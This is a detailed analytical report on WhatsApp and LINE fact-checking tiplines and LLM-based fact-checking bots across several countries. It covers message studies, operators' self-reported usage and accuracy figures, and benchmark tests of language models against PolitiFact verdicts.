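Two-thirds of the claims (384) ended without a verdict. Fact-checkers marked them "out of scope" or "inconclusive", or asked the sender for more information. Some were pleas for help, such as a message that translates as "Somebody please talk to me, the matter is serious". Others were real claims that the staff could not settle, such as a Telugu message announcing a Nobel Prize for fasting on Ekadashi, a Hindu holy day, which they marked "inconclusive". An LLM would very likely have given a verdict on that message, but the records can't show whether that would have been better or worse service.

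Telugu claims ended without a verdict 57% of the time, compared with 64% for English and 74% for Hindi, even though Telugu has far fewer resources for automated language processing. The 110 Telugu claims came from 61 people, so the difference may reflect who happened to write in.

The topics followed the news. COVID-19 accounted for 215 claims, the elections for 143 and everything else for 222. Meedan's list from the same spring gives a better idea of the COVID messages, because it includes tips that nobody had checked. People asked whether honey, pepper and ginger were a cure, whether 5G radiation was the real cause of deaths, and about vaccination during menstruation. Several of these claims had circulated in 2020, and fact-checkers had already debunked them.

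### How choosing checked claims changes the figures

Shahi and Hale studied only tips that fact-checkers had processed, because they wanted claims known to be misinformation. The paper does not report how many text tips the six organisations received in total, so readers cannot calculate what share got an answer. The 66% without a verdict is a share of processed tips only. The uncheckable share of all incoming tips was probably higher, since fact-checkers with limited time would tend to skip greetings and spam.

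The selection also affects the verdicts. Of the 196 claims that received a verdict, 54% were rated false, 17% partly false and 30% true. But fact-checkers usually pick claims that look false and could do harm, so true messages are less likely to enter the sample. Other records suggest that people doubt true things quite often. On X, anyone can ask the platform's AI assistant, Grok, about a post. Wack and Warren (2026) found in *Fact-check?* that, of the posts Grok rated either true or false, 51.4% were rated true. The matching Ekta figure is 36% (58 of 163).

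Tandoc, Seet and colleagues (2024), in *Content tracing*, analysed 238 messages that people in Singapore sent to an open WhatsApp group for checking during the first six months of the pandemic. Nearly half were partly or entirely inaccurate. The most common topic was government policy, and as cases and restrictions increased, the messages became more negative and contained more errors. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Ekta's, because the Singapore study counted every message in its sample, whereas Ekta's numbers depend on which tips fact-checkers took up. Both sets suggest that a useful service has to confirm true messages as well as debunk false ones, since someone who gets no reply about a real change to a registration deadline may wrongly conclude that it was a hoax.

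Shahi and Hale's analysis is also limited to text, and only around 38% of tips in their data were textual claims. *Deepfakes during Elections* (Forum on Information and Democracy, 2024) cites a large collaborative project on India's 2024 general election in which 86% of the fact-checked content was images or video and only 2% was AI-generated. These figures also describe checked items, so they are weak evidence of what people sent in.

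India has had a tipline for suspected AI fakes, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, since March 2024. In *Year of elections*, Raina (2024), who heads the unit, reports that it received hundreds of different audio and video files in its first months, mostly videos. Staff run AI-detection tools on each suspicious file and send it to outside forensic experts if at least three tools detect manipulation. She reports that simple edits with synthetic voices were more common than full deepfakes during the election. This is the operator's own account and gives no breakdown of the files, but it covers audio and video tips, which the 580 text claims do not include.

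### How long people waited

The Ekta paper gives an average of 2.92 days from the first tip about a claim to the published fact-check. Its own figures for each language do not produce that average. Weighting them by the number of claims gives

(271 × 2.15 + 199 × 2.98 + 110 × 3.2) / 580 = 2.63 days

The simple average of the three is 2.78, which doesn't explain the difference either. The paper doesn't include enough information to tell which number is wrong, so the safest summary is "between two and a half and three days." About 94% of the claims had a fact-check within four days, but some took weeks.

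These delays cover only claims that fact-checkers eventually dealt with, so the average leaves out anyone who never got a reply. In an invented example, tiplines receive 1,000 checkable claims, fact-check 200 of them, and finish 94% of those within four days. The published figure would be 94%, but only 188 of the 1,000 claims would have an answer by then.

The average overstates the wait for people who ask later, though, because it is counted from the first time someone sends a claim. Anyone who asks after the fact-check is published can get it immediately, if the software recognises the claim. But at Checkpoint, half of the submissions about a typical claim came in the first five hours. If the 2021 tiplines followed a similar pattern, most people who asked about a rumour did so before the fact-check existed.

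Shahi and Hale also saw users send reminders soon after their first message, and they think many people misunderstand how much human work an answer takes. An LLM's speed would matter most in these first hours, when it has the least evidence to draw on.

### Which languages appear, and why

Of the Checkpoint texts with checkable claims, 47% were in Hindi, 35% in English and 6% in Malayalam, with about 2% each in Marathi, Telugu and Tamil. Proto had advertised the number mostly in Hindi and English, so the percentages reflect its publicity as well as demand. Most of the 257 claims appeared in only one language, but 54 appeared in two to six.

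The 2021 elections were held in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and the territory of Puducherry. None of the three languages Shahi and Hale analysed is the main language in any of these places. The tiplines had also fact-checked tips in Bengali and Tamil, but too few to reach the threshold of 100. The records cannot show whether voters in these places had fewer doubts, did not know about the tiplines, or wrote in and found nobody who could read their message.

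English and Indian-language users also asked about different things. Election claims made up 13% of English tips, 34% of Hindi tips and 37% of Telugu tips. An organisation that read only its English messages would have underestimated how much its users cared about the election. Twenty people wrote in two languages, usually English and one other.

Many people write Hindi in Latin letters, which can cause translation errors. When Shahi and Hale translated their data with Google Translate, the question "Kya Maharashtra lockdown huwa hai" ("Is there a lockdown in Maharashtra?") came out as "Is Maharashtra Lokhadun?". They corrected it by hand, but a bot that translates on its own has nobody to do that.

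### Who writes, and what they send to a bot

The fullest records come from Brazil. *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election*, by Hale and colleagues, covers 49,422 tips that 14,959 people sent to three fact-checking organisations between 1 September and 15 November 2022. The tips included 16,604 videos, 11,463 images, 11,363 links and 8,613 texts, with a small number of audio messages. A bot that could read only text and not follow links would have missed more than four-fifths of the tips.

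Most users (54%) sent a single message, while 5% sent 41% of the unique items, and one person sent 299. The records therefore overrepresent what the most active users saw and doubted.

Most people also kept to one tipline. In the Brazilian data, 93% of the 6,383 people who sent at least two messages sent them all to the same organisation, 7% used two tiplines and 0.6% used all three. Shahi and Hale found nobody who used two of the Ekta tiplines in India, and concluded that each had its own audience. The Brazilian result is similar, but the Indian one is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 59 of the 451 people had more than one claim in the sample, and a person who used two tiplines would show up only if both organisations had fact-checked that person's tips.

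Brazil's election authority, the TSE, also ran a WhatsApp bot, with a feature for checking claims about the election's integrity. It received 223,621 queries in the same period, more than four times as many as the three tiplines together. Texts sent to the fact-checkers averaged 637 characters because people forwarded whole messages, while those sent to the TSE bot averaged 35 characters and looked like web searches.

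The most frequent query, "ballot security", was an example the bot suggested, and many people copied it. Others asked about digital voter cards, where to vote or how to justify not voting. Users also sent variations of "Lula thief" and "Is Lula innocent?" 2,858 times, although the feature was only for concerns about the election process. After the vote, people asked for the results.

Short queries rarely contain a claim. If a user types "ballot security", a fact-checker has nothing to rate, and a bot can't tell whether the person has seen a rumour, wants reassurance or is just curious. A forwarded text provides exact wording to compare with the archive. Operators who replace a tipline with a conversational bot should therefore expect different questions, and may stop receiving the long forwards that showed them what was circulating. Only 18% of the videos, 1% of the images and almost none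 of the texts in the Brazilian data appeared both on the tiplines and in the TSE bot.

Hale and colleagues also tested whether more users meant only more copies of the same rumours. They shuffled the order of the users 100 times and counted how many new claims each extra person brought. The number of different texts rose in nearly a straight line, without levelling off. Across all the data, 78% of the sets of similar items had only one member. Some of that variety comes from the software, which splits one claim into two when the wording differs enough. Even so, an archive-based bot will receive many messages that nobody has checked, however large its audience becomes.

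The comparison with other platforms is less reliable. The team matched the videos against clips from Kwai, a short-video app popular in Brazil. Of the 320 sets with at least ten similar videos, about half contained only clips from WhatsApp and a third only clips from Kwai. But the Kwai clips came from keyword searches, and Kwai stopped returning results for "urnas" (ballot boxes) on 12 October, four days after the collection began, so some of the most relevant videos may be missing.

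The software matched long WhatsApp forwards to short tweets so poorly that the researchers had to add keyword filters and read the results themselves. A rumour that the dead had voted for Lula in dozens of cities reached a tipline 40 minutes before the first matching tweet in their data. Another message, about secret dealings at the TSE, reached a tipline on 5 September, and the first matching tweet appeared on 3 October. The real gap may be shorter, because they had collected no tweets from before 20 September. Fact-checkers who watched only the public platforms would probably have seen shorter versions of many of the same stories and missed some altogether.

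### Rumours that come back

In Taiwan, people forward suspicious messages to fact-checking bots on LINE. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Rumors on a Closed Platform during COVID-19*, obtained 210,221 such messages from January to July 2020 and grouped the 114,124 longer texts with others that had nearly the same wording. They then tracked individual rumours day by day.

One message told people not to leave home until after the Lantern Festival in early February. Users reported it 2,119 times over three and a half months. When the festival passed, senders changed the date to March and later to a festival in June. They also changed the speaker. The message first quoted Zhong Nanshan, a Chinese doctor famous from the SARS epidemic, and on 1 April it began quoting Chen Shih-chung, who led Taiwan's epidemic response. The health ministry announced on 2 April that the message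 was false. Reports peaked at 205 that day and reached 166 on 6 April, after a long holiday weekend.

Another rumour recommended warm salt water or vinegar against the virus. The Taiwan FactCheck Center published a correction on 19 March 2020, and reports of the rumour peaked eight days later, at 265 in one day. MyGoPen, another Taiwanese fact-checking service, was still correcting the claim in October. Wang and colleagues concluded that fact-checks had not effectively slowed these rumours, and that big public events and changes to their wording affected the spread more.

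The second part of that conclusion has better support than the first, because the data contain no comparable rumour that went uncorrected. The data also record reports to a bot, and the researchers warn that these do not show how widely a message was circulating. The peak of 205 reports on 2 April could mean that more people were forwarding the rumour to their friends. It could also mean that the ministry's announcement led people who had already received the rumour to doubt it and send it to the bot, as a fact-checker would want.

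## What operators report about their bots, country by country

Researchers have studied the raw records of only a few tiplines. For most fact-checking bots, the public evidence is a few numbers that the operator gave to a reporter or put in a press statement. These numbers matter because they cover services that answer with an LLM, which most of the older message records do not. But operators have a reason to present their services well.

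The table lists seven services. They differ most in what happens to a claim that nobody has checked yet.

| Service | Operator | App | Where answers come from | Who settles a new claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fátima, Brazil | Aos Fatos, a fact-checking organisation | WhatsApp, Telegram, web | Its own articles | Its journalists, if they take it up |
| Deepfakes Analysis Unit, India | An alliance of fact-checkers, with Meta's support | WhatsApp | Detection tools and expert opinions | Staff and outside experts |
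| AIFA, Malaysia | The communications regulator | WhatsApp | Government sources | Officials, if they issue a statement |
| La Tía del WhatsApp, Venezuela | Efecto Cocuyo, a news site | WhatsApp | Its own database | Its journalists, if they take it up |
| CheckMate, Singapore | A volunteer group | WhatsApp | Earlier verdicts, then votes | Volunteers and AI agents |
| Cofacts, Taiwan | A volunteer project | LINE | Volunteers' replies, plus AI hints | Volunteers |
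| Dubawa, Nigeria | A journalism centre | WhatsApp | Fact-checks and approved news media | The LLM, if approved media cover it |

### Brazil: Fátima and its 94%

According to Nieman Lab's *This Brazilian fact-checking org uses a ChatGPT-esque bot to answer reader questions* (2024), the version of Fátima that searched by keyword had over 75,000 users across platforms. Bruno Fávero, director of innovation at Aos Fatos, gave the number without saying what period it covered or who counted as a user. Nieman Lab dates the chatbot to 2019, so if the count covers everyone who had written in by late 2023, Fátima gained roughly 50 new users a day. If it covers people active in a single month, the service was far larger.

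Aos Fatos opened a trial of the LLM version, FátimaGPT, in November 2023. Horsbrugh reports that seven of the newsroom's roughly 25 people worked on it and that testing took around six months. The full release, named Fátima 3.0, came in early September 2024, according to 何's Taiwan FactCheck Center article *【Global Fact 11】生成式AI助力 打造更強查證聊天機器人* (2024).

That article also states that the model was trained entirely on Aos Fatos's own work. Fávero told Nieman Lab that the bot uses retrieval-augmented generation with an OpenAI model, which is more plausible for a newsroom of this size. OpenAI's model was trained on a vast range of text, not only fact-checks.

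A Nieman Lab reporter asked the bot whether COVID-19 vaccines are safe, and it gave a thorough answer that they are, with a list of sources. When asked for the lyrics of a Brazilian song, the bot said it did not know them. Another reporter, 何, asked in Portuguese and then in Chinese whether Kamala Harris is American. Both replies were in Portuguese and drew on the same fact-check, so the bot could understand Chinese but did not reply in it.

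The best-known figure about Fátima's quality comes from the first few weeks of the trial. Fávero said that 94% of the answers analysed were "adequate" and 6% "insufficient", and that none contained a factual mistake. Neither Nieman Lab nor Horsbrugh says who judged the answers, how many there were, or how Aos Fatos chose them. If the bot's developers did the judging, the assessment was not independent.

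The missing number matters most for the claim of no mistakes. If a bot makes a factual mistake in a share p of its answers, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a bot makes no mistakes in n checked answers, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 6% for 50 answers and 0.3% for 1,000. Without knowing how many of Fátima's answers were checked, a reader can't tell which limit is closer to the one for Fátima.

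The "insufficient" category also excludes questions that the archive could not answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people write in and the archive has nothing on 40 of their questions. The bot correctly tells those 40 people that it doesn't know, answers 54 others and misses 6. Aos Fatos could then report 94% adequate answers, although only 54 people got an answer to their question. The bot's success rate on the 60 questions that the archive could answer would be 90%. It is unclear from the published accounts how Aos Fatos counted such refusals.

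A reviewer who compares each answer with the article behind it will also miss outdated matches, like the five-year-old "False" in the voter-list example. Political balance is also hard to judge from single answers. Fávero noticed that many users tested for balance by asking a question about President Lula and then the same question about Jair Bolsonaro, or about Israel and then Palestine. Each reply in a pair could be adequate even if the two treated the rivals differently.

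Some academic work on Fátima consists of case studies, such as Cabral and Paulino's *O Uso de Robôs no Jornalismo* (2023), which covers the bot before its upgrade. In *Algoritmos contra a desinformação* (2025), an undergraduate thesis at the State University of Piauí, Rodrigues compared the newer Fátima with the general assistants Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot by putting four questions about popular rumours to all three in May 2025.

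Fátima answered two of the questions well, replying that there was no evidence of rigged voting machines in 2022 and that an image of Donald Trump as pope was AI-generated. When asked which falsehoods were circulating about Brazil's "6x1" working week (six days of work and one day off), it gave background and links but didn't name a rumour. When asked whether Lady Gaga, who had just performed in Rio de Janeiro, was a satanist, it replied that it had no information.

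Rodrigues attributes the last reply to the archive having no fact-check on the subject. Aos Fatos would therefore not have counted the reply as insufficient. Gemini and Copilot both rejected the rumour, and Copilot gave sources.

Rodrigues rated Copilot the most complete overall but noted that it did not disclose how it chose its sources. Four questions are too few for a ranking, and Rodrigues alone did the grading, on qualities such as clarity and educational value that favour longer replies. Such comparisons also become outdated quickly. In the thesis, Gemini answered a question about the voting machines poorly in November 2024, but six months later its answer cited audits by three institutions.

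### Bots in Brazil's October 2026 elections

Fátima was still online in January 2026, at the start of the election year. By the October vote, Brazil's electoral authority, the TSE, had its own LLM assistant. *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações sobre eleições* (Peduzzi, 2026) describes ChatVote, which voters could open on the TSE's website or in e-Título, the digital voter-card app. It can also connect to WhatsApp. In October the TSE offered ChatVote to the regional electoral courts for their own sites, according to Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026).

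ChatVote answers procedural questions about where and when to vote, how to justify an absence, and what poll workers must do. The TSE presented the change as a move from closed menus to free conversation. Free conversation suits the short, search-like queries that people typed into the court's WhatsApp bot in 2022, but it leaves open how a procedural assistant should handle other messages from that year, such as "Lula thief".

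The TSE said it would keep monitoring the quality of the answers, and it let users rate them. Ratings are a weak check on accuracy, because a voter who gets a clear, friendly answer with the wrong polling place may rate it highly and discover the mistake only on arrival.

Brazilians who wanted a person to check a rumour could message other numbers. The Senate runs one such service, Senado Verifica, which worked with the electoral courts during the campaign and received most of its requests through WhatsApp, according to Senado Notícias' *Senado Verifica reforça combate à desinformação nas eleições de 2026* (2026).

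General-purpose assistants were also available, under a new rule. The TSE's Resolution 23.755 of 2026 forbids generative AI tools and chatbots from ranking, recommending or suggesting candidates, giving opinions on them, or favouring or disfavouring anyone politically. For its study *Boca de IA* (2026), ITS Rio, a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, asked AI systems "who should I vote for?" in March, before the rule took effect, and again in May, about two months after.

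In August the campaign group Eko reported that chatbots gave false information about the elections and suggested candidates (Lopes, 2026, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*). *Correio Braziliense*, which published the article, ran its own test and found differences between platforms. That same month Nascimento (2026), in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, argued that Brazil had the rule but lacked public tests of whether chatbots complied with it.

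The wording of the ban also creates a problem for fact-checkers, because a bot that calls a candidate's statement false does, in a sense, disfavour that candidate. An archive-based bot can at least cite a named journalist's finding, unlike an open-web assistant that reaches its own verdict.

### India: a tipline for suspected AI fakes

India's best-known new service is the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which belongs to the Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checking organisations. Meta's *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) announced it as a joint project. People forward audio notes and videos and get back an assessment of whether the file is wholly or partly AI-generated. The service does not use an LLM to decide anything, and it offers support in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. The unit also publishes findings on a WhatsApp channel, which can reach people who never sent a tip.

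This reply answers a narrower question than many senders have. If someone forwards a genuine video of an old flood as this week's news, the correct assessment is that AI did not make it, which the sender could easily take as confirmation of the caption. The problem is probably common, since AI-generated content made up little of what fact-checkers examined during India's 2024 election.

The best caseload figure is still Raina's count of hundreds of files in the first months, because Meta's announcement predates the first tips and contains only plans.

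The unit's rule of consulting outside experts when at least three detection tools find manipulation does allow some reasoning about errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff run five tools, each of which catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine files. If the tools err independently of each other, the chance that at least three of them flag a fake is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

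For a genuine file, replacing 0.7 with 0.1 and 0.3 with 0.9 in the same sum gives about 0.01. Under this rule, the experts would avoid checking nearly all genuine files, but they would never see 16% of fakes. The real share of missed fakes could be higher, because detection tools often fail on the same files, such as those from a new voice generator. An operator could estimate that share by sending the experts a random sample of the files that the tools passed.

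Indian fact-checking outlets, including The Quint, have also built bots based on their archives. Factly, another Indian fact-checker, demonstrated a chat tool named Tagore in June 2024 at Global Fact, the annual fact-checkers' conference. Its founder, Rakesh Dubbudu, said the team built a specific database and instructed the model to answer only from it. He recommended that fact-checkers use their own content because this reduces invented answers and copyright problems. Factly had not yet released Tagore when 何 wrote about it, and it presented no test results with the demonstration.

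### Malaysia: when the government runs the bot

Malaysia's AIFA, the Artificial Intelligence Fact-check Assistant, has the largest reported traffic of the newer bots. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), which regulates telecoms and online platforms, runs it. AIFA received 57,782 queries after its launch on 28 January 2025, an average of 2,140 messages a day, according to The Star's *MCMC AI fact-checker gets 57,000 queries since Jan launch*. A deputy head of the MCMC gave the numbers on television on 26 February. At that average, the total covers 27 days, so the count seems to have stopped a few days before the broadcast.

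The same official said Sebenarnya.my, the government's fact-checking site, received more than two million hits a month. At its early rate, AIFA would have handled about 64,000 messages a month. One visit to a website can generate many hits, so the gap in audience is smaller than the gap between these numbers.

Complaints about AIFA's answers followed. Malaysiakini's *MCMC to enhance AI fact-check chatbot with new data for better accuracy* reports that the MCMC responded in a statement to Bernama, the national news agency. The commission promised to keep adding sources, study patterns in users' queries, and write guidelines or a list of frequently asked questions on what AIFA is for.

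More sources should help with questions the bot cannot answer, but will not help when it retrieves the right document and misreads it. Guidelines may stop people from asking the wrong kind of question. Neither measure would show the public how often AIFA is wrong, and the reported statement gives no error rate.

AIFA was still running a year later. Bernama's *AIFA Service On WhatsApp Faces Temporary Disruption* (2026) reported two hours of maintenance on 23 January 2026, during which the MCMC directed people to Sebenarnya.my. That is a sensible backup, but it also gives users the government's account.

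For many rumours, a government source is what a user needs. If a forwarded message claims that the state has moved the payment date for school aid, the best evidence is the ministry's notice, because the ministry sets the date. A bot with access to that notice can answer in seconds.

Suppose a second forwarded message claims that officials diverted the aid money. If the government's archive contains a denial, the bot will match the rumour to it and confidently answer "false". That verdict may be right, but the evidence for it comes from the government whose officials are accused. An independent fact-checker would look for an audit, a court file or a former employee.

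A routine accuracy test could miss this problem. If the MCMC checked AIFA's replies against its own archive, the second reply would score as correct because it matches the archive. The agreement rate would measure how accurately the bot repeats the government's position. To check whether that position is true, an evaluator would need judges and sources from outside the government, at least for claims about ministers, the police and public money.

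The MCMC also enforces the law on online content. In the same television appearance, the official described new licensing rules for large platforms and changes to communications law that strengthen enforcement. Someone who has received an allegation against a minister might reasonably hesitate to send it to the agency along with a phone number. AIFA's records would then contain fewer rumours about the government than Malaysians see. People who distrust the government may also discount AIFA's correct answers.

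Democratic institutions face a similar conflict. Brazil's TSE both runs the voting machines and answers questions about whether they are safe. It can point to outsiders' work, though, such as the audit findings Gemini cited to Rodrigues.

### Venezuela: keeping a bot out of the government's reach

Efecto Cocuyo, a Venezuelan news site, launched La Tía del WhatsApp before the country's 2024 presidential election and gave the bot a foreign phone number to avoid censorship, according to the Latin Times. The number has a Colombian prefix.

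The name means "the WhatsApp aunt" and comes from a common joke about the relative who forwards every hoax. Efecto Cocuyo's character is a woman in her fifties or sixties who checks everything with the help of her nieces and nephews and answers with humour. She first appeared in 2023, in messages that circulated in WhatsApp groups during the opposition's primary.

The bot draws on the site's database and tells users whether a claim is true, false or questionable, and why. The Latin Times report gives no user numbers or accuracy test. A public user count could help a hostile government decide whether the bot was worth blocking, so the lack of figures is weaker evidence of poor results than it would be for AIFA.

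At the 2024 Global Fact conference, Cristina Tardáguila, founder of Agência Lupa and a former deputy director of the IFCN, called for a "super chatbot" that would combine the fact-checks of many organisations. She warned that someone with Russian connections already ran a bot built on collected fact-checks, and argued that such a tool should not belong to a country that punishes journalists. By the end of August, 46 organisations had expressed interest.

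### Singapore, Taiwan and Nigeria

In Singapore, CheckMate counted over 3,700 people and 5,800 submissions by May 2025, or about 1.6 submissions per person, so most users probably wrote only once. It is unclear from these figures whether they were satisfied or gave up. By comparison, the three Brazilian tiplines of 2022 received 3.3 tips per person in eleven weeks.

CheckMate's volunteers and AI agents vote through the same system, so it can track how often the two groups disagree about the same message, which other services cannot easily measure. Publishing that rate would be useful, even though the volunteers are not professional fact-checkers and both groups could agree on a wrong answer. The rate would matter more as traffic grew, because if submissions rise faster than the number of volunteers, the agents cast a growing share of the votes and the service comes to rely more on automatic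 verdicts without anybody having decided that it should. The testing firm Advai has examined the system's security.

Volunteers write the replies for Cofacts, a bot on LINE in Taiwan, and AI helps sort and search the rumours. When a user forwards a message that nobody has answered yet, an LLM lists what looks suspicious in it and suggests ways to check it, but gives no verdict. Billion Lee, a co-founder of the project, described the feature at an event in Europe in April 2024.

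何 tested it with a rumour that Russia had sunk a NATO troop ship and killed more than 7,000 soldiers. Cofacts had no finished reply, and the AI pointed to problems with the message's sourcing, content and use of labels. 何's article presents this as a way to keep users sceptical and encourage critical thinking.

Giving hints instead of a verdict keeps the LLM from stating a falsehood about the event itself, and it still gives users something during the first hours, when most people ask. But a reader who sees three warning signs has in effect been told that the message is probably false. The signs describe how a message is written, so a true notice about a new registration deadline would show most of them if a relative retyped it in a hurry, with no link and four exclamation marks. Cofacts could test how often its hints steer people away from true messages by comparing old hints with the verdicts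 that volunteers reached later.

Nigeria's Dubawa, the fact-checking arm of the Centre for Journalism, Innovation and Development, reports the smallest numbers and is the most open about them. It says its WhatsApp bot answered over 1,100 requests from more than 250 people after its full launch in May 2024, or about 4.4 requests each. Nigeria has more than 200 million people. Dubawa says low engagement is a major problem, along with the weakness of language technology for Nigerian languages. Staff planned to add more languages, including Arabic and French.

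Dubawa also cut the time to verify a claim from 13–15 seconds to 5 seconds. That is an improvement for users, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

The bot draws on fact-checks and approved news media, and if the two disagree, the fact-check prevails. This protects users when a respectable outlet has repeated a hoax, but it does harm when the fact-check is old. If the bot retrieved a fact-check from the last election that rated a deadline extension "False", along with this morning's news of a real extension, the rule as stated would favour the old verdict. A date condition would fix this, for instance by letting a fact-check prevail only over reports published before it.

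### What self-reported figures can and cannot establish

Operators count different things. Aos Fatos counted users, the MCMC counted queries, CheckMate counted both people and submissions, and Dubawa counted requests. A person who sends four messages counts as one user or as four queries. AIFA's 57,782 queries might have come from 50,000 people or from 10,000, and the published figures don't narrow this down.

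A launch month is a poor guide to normal use, because news coverage brings in people who want to try the bot. Many messages will also have contained nothing to check, as in the Indian and Brazilian records.

The number of useful answers depends on several shares multiplied together:

useful answers = messages × share with a question the service covers × share the archive can answer × share answered correctly

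With invented values of 10,000 messages, 40%, 50% and 94%, the result is 1,880 useful answers. The operator could truthfully announce "10,000 queries" and "94% adequate" even if the service had helped fewer than one in five of the people who wrote to it. Raising the last share to 100% would add only 120 useful answers, while doubling the archive's coverage would double the total. For a small archive, the quality of the LLM may not be the main limit.

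Fátima has a useful button for reporting errors, but people write to a fact-checking bot because they do not know the answer, so they are badly placed to notice a wrong one. A low number of reports is equally consistent with an accurate bot and with a plausible bot whose users believe its mistakes. Even a few well-documented wrong answers prove that a failure can happen, as they did for AIFA, but they do not show how often it happens.

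Operators' figures are good evidence that a service exists and that people write to it, and they can track one service over time if the operator keeps counting in the same way. Figures that embarrass the operator are more credible than flattering ones, so Dubawa's admission of low engagement is probably accurate. Operators have almost no information on whether users believed the reply or corrected their family group, because the conversation continues in chats they cannot see.

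A credible accuracy figure would be cheap by comparison. The operator would draw answers at random, include the refusals, and pay outside fact-checkers to judge each one against the evidence available on the day, with separate totals for wrong, missing and outdated answers. The sample needed to estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points requires a sample of 456. At its launch rate, AIFA received that many messages in about five hours.

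## Tests of language models against professional fact-checkers

Operators rarely publish usable accuracy figures, but researchers can produce them for the models behind the bots. They collect claims that professional fact-checkers have already rated, hide the ratings, ask a model for a verdict on each claim, and count how often the two agree. A program can run this test on thousands of claims. The score depends on which claims the researchers chose, what the model could look up, and how they counted "I don't know" answers.

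### How counts become a score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set contains 800 false claims and 200 true ones, and a model gives these verdicts:

| | Model's verdict: "false" | Model's verdict: "true" | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 640 | 40 | 120 | 800 |
| True claims | 60 | 100 | 40 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all claims that the model got right, here (640 + 100) / 1,000 = 74%. A program that labeled every claim false would score higher, at 80%.

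The separate error rates are more informative. The model labelled 40 of the 800 false claims true (5%) and 60 of the 200 true claims false (30%). Someone who forwards a genuine notice about the voter list therefore faces a 30% risk of being told it is false.

On the other 160 claims the model abstained, which means that it declined to choose. Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, use measures that take abstention into account:

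selective accuracy = right verdicts / verdicts given = 740 / 840 = 88%

certainty rate = verdicts given / all claims = 840 / 1,000 = 84%

abstention-friendly accuracy = (right verdicts + abstentions) / all claims = 900 / 1,000 = 90%

An operator could truthfully report a score of 74%, 88% or 90% for the same model, depending on the measure. A bot that refused every question would score 100% on the measure that doesn't penalize refusals.

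The mix of true and false claims also affects how often a "false" verdict is wrong. In the invented test, 60 of the model's 700 "false" verdicts are wrong, or 9%. But about half of the posts that Grok rated either true or false in Wack and Warren's data were true. With that mix and the same error rates, the model would rate 400 of 500 false claims and 150 of 500 true claims as false, so 27% of its "false" verdicts would be wrong.

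Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, so test sets taken from their archives usually contain few true ones. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini with 2,159 ratings by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, which had rated 1,958 of the claims false or mostly false. The model scored how misleading each claim was, and the researchers set a cut-off for counting a claim as false. The model caught 92% of the false claims but recognised only 52% of the true ones. Those figures imply an overall accuracy of about 89%, slightly below the 91% it would have reached by calling every claim false.

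Many researchers therefore report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. GPT-5.4 mini's macro F1 in this test was 0.70.

Some models lean towards "true" rather than "false". Yao and colleagues found that the 2024 models GPT-4o and GLM-4 were better at confirming true claims than at catching false ones. They suspect the true claims were better represented in the training data. A tipline operator can't assume that a model's lean on someone else's test will be the same on the operator's own tips.

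### The PolitiFact test

A Stanford-led team ran the test most relevant to building a fact-checking bot. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, released between about July 2024 and March 2025. They gave each model a claim and the name of whoever made it, and asked it to rate the claim on PolitiFact's six-step scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "Not Enough Information". The main results cover 6,137 claims.

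From memory alone, the standard models had macro F1 scores between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, scored just 0.06 higher on average. The scores were low partly because near misses got no credit. If PolitiFact had rated a claim "True", the answer "Mostly True" counted as wrong, just as "Pants on Fire" did. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy on PolitiFact claims when the only options were true and false.

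Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, to roughly 0.77, and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but the Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search than without it. The Gemini models cited a web page in only 14 of about 12,000 answers, so their scores are poor evidence of what search can do. GPT-4o's search version cited at least one page in 64% of its answers. In 46% it linked to the PolitiFact article on that exact claim, so it could often look up the verdict it was supposed to predict.

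According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99% of the GPT models' sources counted as credible in the ratings of NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites, but the mix leaned left even with PolitiFact excluded. The researchers measured that lean by who shared each site on Twitter. They could not tell whether it came from the models, the search tools or the web itself.

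In the last condition, the researchers gave the models evidence from 24,451 PolitiFact articles that GPT-3.5 had summarised. For each claim, the models received the three, six or nine summaries with the closest embeddings. GPT-4o reached 0.90 with this evidence, up from 0.27 from memory. The average gain across all models was 233%, which is so large partly because the starting scores were low.

This condition did best because the model usually had the answer in its prompt and only had to pick the right summary and copy the label. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and the summary of the right article was among the top three 96% of the time and among the top six 98%. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that LLMs are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. The experiment supports the claim about access, but it can't show that a model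 would reach the right verdict from evidence alone, because the evidence came with the verdict attached.

An archive-based bot such as Fátima is only supposed to pass on what a journalist found. The PolitiFact result suggests that models from 2024 could already do this well if the archive held the right article. It is much weaker evidence for letting an LLM decide the verdict itself.

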